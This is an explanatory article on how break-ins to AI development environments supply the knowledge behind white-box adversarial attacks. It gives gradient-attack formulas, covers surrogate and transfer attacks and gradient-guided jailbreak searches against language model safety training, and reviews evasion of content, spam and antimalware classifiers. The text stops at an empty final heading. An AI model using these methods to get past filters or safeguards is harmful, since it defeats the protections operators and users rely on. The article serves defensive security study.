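# Intrusion into AI development environments as preparation for white-box attacks

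## How a break-in can prepare an attack on a model

An AI development environment consists of the data stores, code repositories, training clusters, experiment records and model storage that an organisation uses to make a model, along with the accounts that give access to them. Someone who enters these systems without permission, or abuses the permission they have, can steal the model and run it, tamper with it, or just read what is there. What they read may later help them design inputs that make the model fail once other people depend on it. If they design those inputs with full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, the result is a white-box attack. The break-in that supplied this knowledge may have been the defender's earliest chance to anticipate the attack.

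### How developers build a model, and where they keep it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a range from a few of these numbers to hundreds of billions (Lohn, 2020). In a neural network, the type of model behind most current systems, the numbers are called weights, and they are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring how far each output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the outputs are mostly right, on new examples as well as those used in training.

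The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, divides the work on a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of it through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adapt the model to its purpose using narrower data and a procedure that rewards good answers, alternating this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. The fourth stage, system integration, turns the model into a product. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. In the fifth stage, deployment, developers release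 the product to users, and in the sixth they continue to update it.

Companies often keep the finished model on their own servers. Users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they receive only the model's answers. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so an attacker doesn't need to break in to get them.

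Every stage of model development produces files. Training data sit in data stores and sometimes also with the contractors who label them. Repositories hold the code that prepares the data, defines the network and runs the training. Experiment records list each run's settings and test results, including poor ones. During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. When training ends, the developers copy the final weights to the machines that run the model for users. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) sort the parts an attacker can target into learned models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware. They warn that conventional security assessments often overlook the risks specific to AI.

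### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how one attack on a model can assist another, write it as

x_adv = x + δ

where x is the original input and δ a change that the attacker computes so as to make the model's loss as large as possible. To keep the change inconspicuous, the attacker usually puts a limit on its size. This is training turned round. A developer holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down; an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example to drive the loss up. The calculation is much the same in both cases, and to do it directly the attacker needs the weights.

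Lohn made such an example to show how little effort it takes. He started with a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown. A common image classifier, which had no category for universities, labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. His program then made a series of small changes to the pixels. The picture looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. He produced many versions of the attack in one afternoon. Each had at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. He also had an exact copy of the model. He compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type.

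Marcus Comiter (2019) argues in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that such small changes work because a model stores patterns without understanding the concepts behind them. A classifier that recognises stop signs almost perfectly has only found that certain arrangements of red pixels and letter shapes go with the label "stop sign", so an attacker only has to disturb those arrangements. The training data may cover stop signs in sun, in shade and at night, but it cannot cover every artificial variation a person could invent.

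Content filters are an everyday case. Social networks use models to screen uploaded pictures because there are too many for staff to check. Comiter reports that Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, and that its algorithms had flagged 96 percent of them. Someone who wants to post a forbidden picture can change its pixels slightly until the filter classes it as harmless, while people still see the same picture. Nothing crashes and no data go missing, so the network may not find out for a long time.

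An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can search for the right pixels by uploading one version of the image after another and seeing which survive. This is slow, and the operator can notice it. Comiter imagines an operator who sees the same image arrive a hundred times and has to decide whether the sender is a diligent developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a gap. An attacker with a private copy of the filter can run all hundred trials on their own computer and then upload once.

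In chat systems, the altered input is a prompt worded to get past the safeguards, usually called a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that jailbreaks have become more difficult, though users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

### Conventional cyberattacks and attacks on models

A conventional cyberattack exploits faulty software, a careless configuration or a stolen credential. Smith and Ingram describe one that struck AI developers in late 2022. Attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, giving it the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. The standard installer gave the public index priority, so it fetched the malicious package, which collected user names, system settings and files from the machines it reached and sent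 them out. The attack did not involve a model. It exploited the order in which the installer searched for packages, a kind of weakness that people can correct once they know about it.

An attack on a model exploits what the model has learned, and it can succeed even when all the software runs as its programmers intended. Comiter argues that there is no bug to patch, because the weakness comes from how current methods learn. Lohn compares it to a hardware flaw, which is hard to fix once the product is in use. The attacker may not need access to the target's computers. Both give the example of a car's vision model that mistakes a stop sign for a different sign after someone puts a sticker or a few pieces of tape on it.

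Still, a cyberattack can make an attack on a model possible. Security engineers sort the harms of a cyberattack into breaches of confidentiality (unauthorized reading), integrity (unauthorized changes) and availability (the system stops working). Comiter connects the first two to models. An intruder who breaches integrity can poison the model by corrupting its training data or weights so that it comes out flawed. An intruder who breaches confidentiality can obtain the data and model details needed to engineer what Comiter calls input attacks, which include adversarial examples. In Lohn's military example, an adversary who cannot get hold of a spy drone might make an educated guess about the model it carries, then break into the company that designs the drone to uncover that model.

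Smith and Ingram observe that, for someone who already has access, a plain cyberattack on the AI component is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. An intruder who can change the weights doesn't need to calculate how to alter an image's pixels. Using a break-in to prepare a white-box attack makes sense in narrower circumstances. The intruder may be able to read files but not alter them, or may be unable to reach the deployed copy, as with the drone. Or the intruder may want the operator to keep trusting the model, which will pass every check for tampering because it hasn't been changed.

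The person who breaks in doesn't have to be the one who attacks the model. Duddu and colleagues study chains of attacks in which each attack yields knowledge that the next one requires, and they point out that the people carrying out successive attacks can be strangers who trade through a marketplace. Their chains begin with queries to a running model rather than a network intrusion, but stolen files could be traded in the same way.

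### Comiter's argument of 2019

Comiter was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard when he wrote his paper for the Belfer Center, a research centre on security and international affairs at the Harvard Kennedy School. The paper, intended for policymakers, is an early account of the whole idea, from the theft of information to the defender's response.

A trained model is a digital file that an intruder can copy. With the file, the attacker can craft adversarial examples by what Comiter calls "simple textbook optimization methods", for which public software already existed in 2019. An intruder who gets only the training data can train their own model on it and design an attack against that model, and the attack has a good chance of working on the original too. Organisations guard their passwords closely but protect datasets, model files and notes on their tools much less, since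 few of them think of these as material for an attack. Where several systems are built from one expensive dataset, as Comiter expected in the US military, a single theft exposes them all.

In his discussion of armed forces, he writes that a hack meant only to gather information for a later attack would not necessarily trigger any notification, especially if the intruder only wants to learn which datasets or tools the other side uses. The adversary may then save the attack for an extremely important occasion, to avoid revealing that the system is compromised. In that case, monitoring the model's performance would show nothing wrong until the attack is used, when a failure matters most.

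He therefore concludes that operators should try to detect attacks while attackers are still formulating them. He recommends better intrusion detection for the systems that hold data and models, and thinks ordinary computer security tools will suffice where these assets sit in one central repository. He also recommends watching for patterns of use that look like probing in models that anyone can query. Either kind of alarm should trigger a response plan that the operator has already written.

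Comiter accepts that an attack on a model can succeed without a break-in. In one of his examples, a military trains a model to recognise an enemy's aircraft by their radar signatures, encrypts its data perfectly and detects every intruder. The enemy can still build a similar dataset because it owns the aircraft. Comiter's argument that break-ins can prepare attacks rests on laboratory demonstrations and the long record of ordinary hacking. He documents no incident in which somebody broke into a development environment, learned how a model worked and then defeated it with an adversarial example. He also wrote before chat systems came into wide use, when the standard example was an image classifier and a road sign.

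### The claim in five premises

"Surveillance" can mean watching by either the adversary or the defender, so two separate terms are used below. Reconnaissance is when an adversary gains access to learn how a model works, rather than to take it for use or alter it. Monitoring is the defender's recording and analysis of what happens in the development environment.

With the two apart, the claim that a break-in can serve as a warning of a later attack on the model comes down to five premises:

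1. The development environment holds information that is useful for designing an attack on the deployed model.
2. That information adds materially to what an outsider could do without it.
3. Intruders or insiders can get it.
4. Monitoring can notice them.
5. The notice comes early enough to help.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises, and each can fail separately. An attacker might learn nothing from a detailed training log that a few thousand API queries would not reveal. The intrusion would then threaten the company's trade secrets, but a defender would be wrong to treat it as preparation for an attack on the model. If the information is valuable and within an intruder's reach, but monitoring misses people who only read, the break-in prepares the attack just as well and the defender gets no warning from it. Timing is also a problem, because the defender must act between the first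 sign of the intruder and the first use of the attack, without knowing in advance when the attack will come.

Even if all five are granted, the conclusion is a matter of probability. People break into technology companies for money, for a free copy of a product or for somebody's email, and most of what they do there has no connection with adversarial examples. An operator who finds an intruder among the training data has reason to think an attack on the model is more likely, and how much more likely depends on what the intruder looked at.

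## White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks

What an intruder has read limits the attacks they can later design. Researchers classify attacks on models by how much the attacker knows. They broadly agree on the names of the levels but not on the boundaries between them.

### Levels of knowledge

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, an early survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), uses two levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has some information about the model or its training data, which may be the learning algorithm, the network's structure, the weights, or all, part or just a summary of the data. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and works from what anyone can observe, such as its answers to chosen inputs. The white-box category is therefore very wide, covering both someone who has seen a summary of the dataset and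 someone who has copied every weight. The survey also applies these definitions inconsistently, because its overview of attacks on finished models lists some attackers as black-box even though they have the training data.

The current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks on AI into three levels by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data, the architecture (how the network's units connect) and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to query the model. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may have data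 similar to the training data and know which features the model uses.

Another of NIST's grey-box examples is an attacker who knows the model and its weights but not the training data. By that definition, an intruder who copies only the finished weights is a grey-box attacker. Yet NIST's chapter on adversarial examples requires a white-box attacker to know only the architecture and the weights. The second definition suits this subject better, because calculating an adversarial example doesn't involve the training data. An attacker who has the complete model therefore counts as white-box here, whether or not they have seen the data.

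Under NIST's definition, a white-box attacker may also know the defences around the model and design the attack to get past them. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Someone who steals a chat model's weights without learning that a separate filter checks its answers has white-box knowledge of the model but only partial knowledge of the product.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attackers by what they can do. Some attacks only require sending the model an input, while others require a very large number of queries, access to internal information, or the ability to tamper with the data, the training program or the model.

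### Knowledge and control

An attacker can know a model without being able to change it. NIST lists control of the training data, the source code and the model's parameters as separate capabilities, and notes that access to them, even without control, may be crucial for a stronger white-box attack. An adversarial example requires knowledge of the model and control over one input, whereas poisoning requires control over the training data, the code or the model.

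Knowledge of a model and the ability to influence it don't always go together. An intruder with a read-only account can copy a checkpoint but can't alter it. NIST describes how an attacker could buy expired web domains that appear in a public list of training material and replace the pages there. The attacker would then control some of the training data, but might know nothing about the models trained on it. A customer who adapts a model through a company's fine-tuning service changes its weights without seeing them.

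None of these three works covers the break-in itself. Papernot and colleagues call access to the machines that hold the data and model a traditional access control problem and set it aside. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, and Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that protection against unauthorised network access is already in place. As a result, this literature mostly treats white-box knowledge as an assumption. NIST calls it a very strong one and says that researchers make it mainly to test defences against the worst case. An attacker can gain this knowledge by breaking into a development environment or, as Papernot and colleagues point out, by reverse engineering a compressed copy of the model that a company ships inside a phone.

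### Gradient attacks

Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x whose right answer is y. The attacker looks for a change d (the δ of the earlier formula) that solves

maximise J(θ, x + d, y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

where dᵢ is the change to the i-th feature of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and e is the most that any feature may change. Other attacks limit the overall size of the change or the number of features it touches. Papernot and colleagues describe one that altered an average of 4 percent of the pixels in images of handwritten digits and obtained the wrong label it aimed for 97 percent of the time.

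The attacker finds d with the help of the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per feature. The slope gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises when feature i increases and the other features stay the same. For a small change,

J(θ, x + d, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

Each term contains only one component of d, so the attacker can choose the components separately. Where the slope is positive, they raise the feature by the full e, and where it is negative they lower it by e:

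d = e · sign(g)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method, which uses the signs of the slopes but not their sizes. Goodfellow and his colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. With e = 0.25, people could still read the digits, but one neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. They also changed the label of a photograph with e = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. To keep the altered input valid, attackers clip any pixel that would leave the permitted range, such as 0 to 255 (reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

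The approximation becomes less accurate as the input moves away from x. An iterated version of the method therefore takes several steps of a smaller size a and recalculates the gradient after each one:

d ← clip(d + a · sign(g at x + d))

Here, clip brings any component beyond the limit back to e or −e. NIST credits Kurakin and colleagues with the iterated sign method. A related attack, projected gradient descent, also works with other limits on the size of d. An attacker seeking a particular wrong answer can reverse the direction to lower the loss for that answer.

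Both the one-step and the iterated method need the weights because they find the slopes by backpropagation, which developers also use in training. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's weights and by the slopes of its units' responses, until it reaches the input. Someone who has the weights can do this on their own computer.

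### Estimating the gradient from queries

A black-box attacker can measure the slopes instead, provided the model returns a score or a probability along with its label. The attacker submits x, then submits it again with feature i raised by a small amount t, and compares the losses:

gᵢ ≈ [J(θ, x + t in feature i, y) − J(θ, x, y)] / t

Attackers don't need θ to estimate the gradient, because they can calculate the loss from the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Estimating the gradient one feature at a time takes n + 1 queries for n features. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one estimate would take 150,529 queries, and an iterated attack would need a new estimate at every step.

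The attacker can save queries by changing all the features at once in a random direction. The loss rises more when that direction is closer to the gradient, so an average of many random directions, each weighted by the rise it produced, approximates the gradient. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

If the model returns only a label, the attacker has no scores to compare. The Boundary Attack, the first method for this case, moves the input randomly along the boundary where the label changes and rejects steps that fail.

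### Surrogate models and transfer

The stand-in that Comiter's intruder trains on stolen data is an example of what researchers call a surrogate. A grey-box attacker may also give the surrogate the target's architecture. The attacker knows all the surrogate's weights, so they can use the gradient methods on it. The resulting inputs often fool the target too, which researchers call transfer. NIST cites several papers which found that models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. It also reports that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is.

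Papernot and colleagues consider merely reading the training data to be probably the weakest attack on the training phase. They call such attacks "offline attempts at model reconnaissance".

An outsider can also train a surrogate by sending the target made-up inputs and using its answers as training data. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which MetaMind, an online service, misclassified 84.24 percent of the inputs that attackers had prepared with such a surrogate. Attackers therefore don't need to break in to build a surrogate, and a stolen dataset helps them only to the extent that it improves the surrogate.

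Some defences make the weights less useful to an attacker by training the model so that its loss is almost flat around ordinary inputs. The slopes there are close to zero, so the sign method has little to follow, although the model still makes mistakes slightly further away. Papernot and colleagues report that an attacker got past such a defence with a surrogate, because the surrogate had usable slopes. Researchers later designed a white-box attack against these defences too. According to NIST, it replaces the part of the calculation that hides the slopes with an approximation, so the attacker needs to know how the defence works as well as have the weights.

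### A worked example with 1,000 features

A linear classifier makes the differences easy to calculate. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and decides by the sign of the total:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

NIST traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. Suppose the model is such a filter and blocks a message when its score s is above zero. It has 1,000 continuous features, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker's message scores 0.6, and they want to bring the score below zero while changing each feature as little as possible.

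An attacker who knows the signs of all the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight by e and raises every feature with a negative weight by e. Each change reduces the score by 0.01e, so together they reduce it by 1,000 × 0.01 × e = 10e. The score reaches zero at e = 0.06, and any larger e gets the message through. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same sum to explain adversarial examples. With n features and an average weight size of m, the score moves by emn, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. In a linear model with two classes, changing features by sign in this way gives exactly the most damaging change allowed. It raised the error rate of their linear model for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6 to 99 percent.

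An attacker who knows nothing might pick the 1,000 signs at random, again with e = 0.06. Each feature then moves the score up or down by 0.0006, and most of these movements cancel. The typical total is 0.0006 × √1000, or about 0.02, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. For the typical movement to be as large as 0.6, e would have to be about 1.9, and even then only about one attempt in six would succeed. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against a much smaller, calculated change. Training on noise doesn't help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with random changes of the same size as the attack's, it still misclassified 86.2 percent of their adversarial digits, compared with 17.9 percent for a network they trained on adversarial examples.

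A surrogate falls between these two cases. If 80 percent of its signs match the target's, 800 features push the score down and 200 push it up, which leaves a net effect of 600. The score falls by 600 × 0.01 × e = 6e, so the attacker needs e = 0.10. More generally, with a share p of the signs right,

e = 0.06 / (2p − 1)

At 90 percent the necessary change is 0.075, and it grows without limit as p approaches one half. In this case, a surrogate that gets a fifth of the signs wrong makes the necessary change two-thirds larger. The attacker also sees the surrogate's score, which may differ from the target's, so they have to allow a margin or send a test message to check that the change is large enough.

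Finally, suppose the attacker has no inside knowledge but the filter reveals its score. They submit the original message once and then 1,000 variants, each with a different feature raised. If the score goes up, that feature's weight is positive. After 1,001 queries they know every sign and can use e = 0.06 like the white-box attacker. The operator could make this harder by rounding the score to two decimals. Raising one feature by 0.1 changes the score by only 0.001, which wouldn't show after rounding, so the attacker would have to make larger changes. The operator might also notice 1,001 nearly identical messages.

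### How real networks differ

In the linear example, the weights are the slopes of the score, and they are the same for every message. A neural network's slopes depend on the input, so they change as the attacker alters it. An estimate that took thousands of queries may become less useful after one step. A surrogate may also have the signs of most slopes right for one picture and far fewer for another.

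Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are nevertheless close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. A test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the strict form of this argument, which implies that an ordinary input and its adversarial version lie in a single region where the network behaves linearly. The two lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the sign method than in a random direction. Many experiments have shown that the attack still works, but the sums above can't be used to predict how large a change a particular network will tolerate.

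Real weights also differ in size, so an attack built on a surrogate loses little strength when the surrogate has the wrong sign for a small weight. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with more than two classes, a single change usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once. Some inputs restrict the attacker further. A program file has to keep working after the change, and NIST cites network security research in which methods designed for images produced impossible inputs.

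Queries also reveal less about a neural network. In the linear case, the attacker could divide each change in score by the change in the feature to get the weight, and so copy the whole model. NIST calls this model extraction and notes that it is often a step toward other attacks. For neural networks, it cites a proof that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a copy with identical behavior is computationally prohibitive. Attackers can still recover parts of a model, and researchers have obtained one layer of large commercial language models through queries alone. An intruder who copies the weight file does not need to extract the model through queries.

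### Attacks on privacy

Weights can also help an attacker learn about the people whose records a developer used for training. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where finding that a person's history was in the dataset exposes their financial past. One widely used test relies on the loss. Training lowers the loss on the records in the dataset, so the attacker guesses that a record was included if

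J(θ, x, y) < τ

where τ is a threshold, for example the average loss on the training records.

An outsider can run this test with queries if the model returns probabilities. Kiribuchi and colleagues suggest that operators make the probabilities less precise or return only the top prediction. This doesn't hinder someone who has the weights, because they can calculate the exact loss on their own machine for as many records as they like. It is less clear how much more often they would guess right than an outsider. NIST lists both white-box and black-box membership tests without ranking them, and most published tests are black-box.

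The weights matter more when the attacker doesn't already have the record. According to NIST, researchers have reconstructed training examples from the parameters of some fairly simple neural networks. An intruder who copies a model without reaching the data store may therefore still learn something about the training data. Developers can limit this with differential privacy, a way of training that bounds how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. The bound applies to the weights, so it still holds if they are stolen. Differential privacy doesn't stop the thief from using the weights to design adversarial examples.

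### Language models

Gradient attacks are less direct on language models than on image models, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a small amount. The attacker can still calculate how the loss would respond to changes in the model's internal representation of the text, and use this to decide which changes of wording to try. NIST describes searches of this kind for inputs that defeat safety training. Some of the inputs found this way work with many different requests and transfer to other models, so an attacker can use a model with public weights as a surrogate for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

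Using gradients is one of several ways to attack a language model. NIST also covers random search, programs that use one model to write jailbreaks for another, and jailbreaks written by hand, such as asking the model to play a role. Many of these methods need only ordinary chat access. An intruder who steals the model's weights can search for attacks privately and with better guidance, but outsiders already have workable methods.

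## What each part of the development environment reveals

The first of the five premises is that a development environment holds information useful for designing an attack on the deployed model. This is obvious for the final weights, but less so for a training log or a conversation between two engineers. An intruder may not know at first which of these exist or where to find them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by an American non-profit, lists this search as a separate stage called Discovery, in which adversaries explore the system and its network before deciding how to act. Their options afterwards depend on which items they find and how long those items still describe the model in use.

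### The main assets

The table gives typical locations and the level of knowledge that each item provides on its own.

| Asset | Where it usually sits | Knowledge it gives | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Model storage; the machines that run the model | White-box, together with the architecture | When the developer replaces the model |
| Earlier checkpoints | Training cluster; backups | Grey-box, close to white-box for late ones | Slowly, while newer versions descend from them |
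| Architecture and configuration files | Code repository; often next to the weights | Grey-box, and weak alone | At the next redesign |
| Training data | Data stores; labelling contractors | Grey-box | Slowly, because developers reuse datasets |
| Preprocessing and feature code | Code repository; often also users' devices | Grey-box | Seldom, because a change usually means retraining |
| Input and output filters, with thresholds | Model storage; configuration of the live product | White-box for the filter, grey-box for the product | Threshold: at any time. Filter weights: at the next retraining |
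| Internal test sets and records of failures | Test repositories; issue trackers | Grey-box, sometimes with working attacks | Failure by failure, as developers fix them |
| Experiment logs | Tracking servers | Grey-box, mostly indirect | Within months for details, later for general lessons |
| Staff documents and messages | Shared drives, email, chat | Grey-box; a guide to everything else | Varies from days to years |

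Most items are more useful to an attacker in combination. Weights are of little use without the architecture, and a threshold is no use to someone who doesn't know which score it applies to.

### Weights and checkpoints

A weight file often comes with much of what an intruder needs to run it. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that run on phones, lists the contents of a typical packaged model: the weights, the network's structure, the format of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as the list of labels or the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a language model reads. Attackers can extract such models from the phone, so if a developer ships a complete model to customers, breaking into the development environment reveals little more about its weights.

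A red team, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf to test it, has used this approach against a live service. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, an online copy of a MITRE ATLAS case, describes how the team used the target model and its data to design evasive inputs offline. The team then submitted these inputs through an exposed API, confirmed they worked on the production system, and used them to evade the model.

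Developers can't recall a stolen weight file, but they can retire the model it belongs to. However, they usually train the replacement from an existing checkpoint, so successive versions are related, and an attack designed on one may work on the next.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this kind of inheritance in language models. Adversarial prompts designed on a pretrained model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed on unrelated models did. The attacker had the pretrained model but knew nothing about the fine-tuning data or settings. The pretrained models were public, so the study supports the same conclusion about stolen checkpoints by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because later training also starts from an early checkpoint's weights and changes them to produce the final model.

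The study also suggests that knowing which model a product was built from can be valuable to an attacker. Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model whose weights anyone can download, without saying which one. The attacker in the study knew this parent model. An intruder could learn its name from one line in a configuration file, and would then have white-box access to a close relative of the product without taking any weights.

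### A partial copy of the weights

An intruder may get only part of a weight file, for example because the transfer stops halfway. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) measured how useful partial weights are to an attacker, although their attacker obtained them in another way. They assumed that the attacker could run an ordinary program on the same machine as the target model, as customers of a shared cloud service might. The program caused tiny electrical faults in the memory chips and used them to infer individual bits of the weights stored nearby. The attacker also knew the architecture and had about 8 percent of the training images, but never saw the target's answers.

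Each weight in the target took up eight bits. The first bit is the most informative because it shows whether the weight is positive or negative, which halves the range of possible values. The second bit halves the range again. Rakin and colleagues used these bits to train a surrogate. If they had recovered all eight bits of a weight, they fixed it at its exact value. If they had only the first few, they kept the weight within the remaining range during training and pulled it towards the middle of that range. The other weights could take any value that suited the training images. They then attacked the surrogate with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.031, and tried the resulting images on the target.

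The targets were three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The figures below are the percentages of adversarial images that the target still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| What the attacker had | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| First bits, after 3.9 days | 54.8 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
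| First bits, after 7.8 days | 12.5 | 7.6 | 37.6 |
| First bits, after 10.4 days | 2.2 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| All usable bits, after 17.3 days | 1.9 | 1.7 | 17.2 |
| Complete model (white-box) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

After 10.4 days the attacker had the first bit of about 90 percent of the weights, which is less than an eighth of all the bits in the model. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, this is about 1.2 megabytes. These bits were nearly enough to match a white-box attack on both ResNet models, and another week of collecting the remaining bits made almost no difference. The attacker in the worked example also needed only the signs of the weights, though the linear spam filter in that example only loosely resembles a neural network.

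The value of a partial copy isn't proportional to its size. After 3.9 days, the attack was only slightly better than one designed from the architecture alone. An intruder who gets only a fragment may therefore gain very little, so cutting off a transfer early may prevent most of the harm.

DeepSteal was also much weaker in some settings. On VGG-11, it fell well short of the white-box attack. On German traffic signs, the target classified 43.5 percent of DeepSteal's adversarial pictures correctly, compared with 4.3 percent under a white-box attack and 68.3 percent when the attacker knew only the architecture. Rakin and colleagues attribute DeepSteal's weaker result on the signs to the larger pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the target classified 6.6 percent correctly under DeepSteal, 0 percent under the white-box attack and 42.7 percent when the attacker knew only the architecture.

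The architecture-only attack is also a weak baseline. Rakin and colleagues cite a black-box attack on ResNet-18 that used no stolen weights and whose surrogate had a different architecture, Inception-V1. It reduced the target's accuracy to 20.5 percent, while DeepSteal reduced it to 1.2 percent in the same comparison. Against this baseline, the stolen bits lowered accuracy by about 19 more percentage points, rather than the 60 or so that the first comparison suggests.

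The DeepSteal experiment ran on a test machine the researchers had set up, and it targeted the kind of computer that runs a finished model. An intruder who can reach the weights in a development environment would probably copy whole files. DeepSteal is relevant here mainly as evidence that an incomplete or damaged copy can sometimes be almost as useful to an attacker as a perfect one.

### Architecture and training data

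In DeepSteal, knowing the architecture alone gave the weakest attack, and a later study also suggests that this knowledge has limited value. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) compared 180 ways of copying an image classifier by querying it and training a substitute on the answers. The study varied the substitute's architecture, the attacker's data, the number of queries and the method of choosing them, and tested each combination on three targets. It concludes that attackers should choose an architecture that suits their own data and don't need to match the target's. Most of the 44 earlier papers it reviews also tested attacks in which the substitute's architecture differed from the target's.

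The data made more difference. Substitutes imitated the target better when the attacker's pictures were more complex than the original training set, and generally worse when they were simpler. This supports Comiter's view that stolen training data are useful to an attacker, but they aren't always necessary, because pictures from another collection for the same task also worked well. Where suitable data are easy to gather, as with ordinary photographs, stealing the developer's set saves an intruder some effort. The theft matters more when outsiders can't collect anything similar, as might happen with medical scans or military sensor recordings.

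Oliynyk and colleagues measured how accurately a substitute imitates the target and how often the two give the same label. They didn't test whether adversarial examples designed on the substitute also fool the target. A substitute can match the target's labels almost perfectly and still have different weak points. In DeepSteal's traffic-sign test, a substitute built from the architecture alone agreed with the target on 98 percent of ordinary pictures, but more than two-thirds of the adversarial pictures designed on it failed to fool the target.

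A dataset can also help an attacker who has no surrogate model. The attacker can see which situations are rare or missing, such as road signs under snow, and try those first. Developers can close these gaps later by adding the missing cases, but the rest of the dataset will often remain in use for years.

### Feature code and the Kaspersky exercise

For many models, a program first processes the input, such as by resizing a picture and adjusting its brightness values, or by reducing a file to a fixed list of measurements called features. The attacker's change to the input has to survive this step, so it helps to know exactly what the step does. A developer keeps the code for this step in a repository but may also include it in an app that runs on customers' devices, even if the model stays on the company's servers.

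Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, examined this arrangement in *How to Confuse Antimalware Neural Networks* (2021). The company built a neural network similar to the one in its product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The features included the sizes of a file's parts, statistics about its bytes and the pieces of text it contained. The researchers then altered malicious programs so that the network would class them as harmless. They only added material to the files, to keep the programs working.

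Attacks that used full knowledge of the network got about 89 percent of the malicious files past it. Changing only the text features worked for 80 percent of the files, and changing only the byte statistics worked for about 73 percent. A developer who corrected only the weakness in the text features would therefore have left the network open to attacks on the byte statistics.

For the grey-box test, the researchers no longer used the network's weights. They assumed that customers' computers calculate the features and send them to a model on the company's servers, so an attacker could learn how to calculate the features by studying the software on their own computer. They gathered a new collection of files and labelled it once with the complete antivirus product and once with the original network. They then trained several surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers and designed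 their attacks on those. The altered files also got past the original network. The grey-box attack needed more steps than the white-box attack but succeeded about as often, and in some cases more often.

AVID's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, slightly overstates the result in saying that feature knowledge is enough for an attack. The attackers also had a large collection of files and could get a label for any file by scanning it. They attacked a network resembling the product's, while the product itself combines several models with detection rules and passes difficult cases to human analysts. Still, the exercise shows that someone who knows the features and can obtain labels may not need the weights or the original training data, and that feature code in a customer's app gives an outsider the same advantage as an intruder.

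### Filters and thresholds

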